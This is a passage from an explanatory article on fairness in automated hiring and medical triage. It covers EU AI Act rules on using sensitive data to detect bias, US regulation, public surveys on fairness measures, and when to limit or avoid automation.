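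The amendment also covers the use of sensitive personal data to measure bias. An auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation (though not on sex or age). The new wording, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored the stricter test. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that organizations that use high-risk systems, and those that build or use other AI systems, can also rely on the exception, but only to prevent unlawful discrimination or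 risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Who should choose

None of the three laws specifies which fairness target an organization must adopt. New York City requires publishing one measure, Colorado requires explanations and review, and the EU will require risk management and checks for bias. In practice, a software vendor or an employer often chooses the target, and their interests differ from those of the applicants.

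Surveys of the public don't give a clear answer either. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) found that demographic parity came closest to ordinary people's judgements in scenarios about crime and skin cancer. *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison and colleagues, 2020) asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of models for granting bail. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but on every trade-off a sizeable minority strongly preferred the other option. The participants in both studies were not people whom the models would have judged.

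Public opinion is clearer on whether to use AI at all. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 71% of American adults opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision. In the same survey, 47% thought AI would be better than people at evaluating all applicants in the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Many people apparently expect AI to be more consistent but still want a person to decide.

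The people a system affects can also help design it. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and organizations that received the food each built a model of how they would share out donations, and the final system combined the models by a vote. This process makes competing priorities visible before the system starts making decisions, though it doesn't end disagreement. An employer would also have more trouble reaching future applicants than a charity has reaching the people it serves.

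It would be sensible for lawmakers to set the legal limits and for clinicians and patients to judge medical harm. An employer or hospital would then publish its fairness target, the weight it gives each kind of error and its reasons, so that outsiders could challenge them. Applicants and patients should have a say in those weights because they suffer most from false negatives.

### When not to automate

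If an organization decides not to automate a decision, people will make it, and their biases may be worse than the model's. The organization should therefore compare the model with its current staff, not with an ideal judge. A triage model as inconsistent as Nemotron-3-Super would probably fail even a lenient comparison with hospital staff, whichever fairness target the hospital chose.

Automation is also hard to defend when nobody can say what the model should predict. If managers disagree about what makes a good team leader, a model trained on their past choices will produce scores that don't show the disagreement. A rubric can help only once they agree on what belongs in it. How soon a mistake must be corrected also matters. A rejected applicant in Colorado may benefit from an explanation and a second look within a few weeks, but a patient with undetected bleeding in the brain needs the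 mistake corrected that day.

An organization can limit a model's role instead of abandoning the model. For example, a hospital could let a model raise the urgency level a nurse assigned but never lower it. The model could then catch some emergencies the nurse missed without directly overruling a decision to treat someone urgently. This wouldn't remove bias entirely, because a model that raised mostly men's levels would still move women back in the queue.

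If an employer has 200 qualified applicants for five interview slots, and their scores differ by no more than the model's random variation, it could choose among them by lottery. The employer would lose little information, and rejected applicants would have a fresh chance with the next employer, which they don't always have when employers share the same screening software. From January 2027, Colorado will require developers to tell customers about known circumstances in which a tool should not be used.
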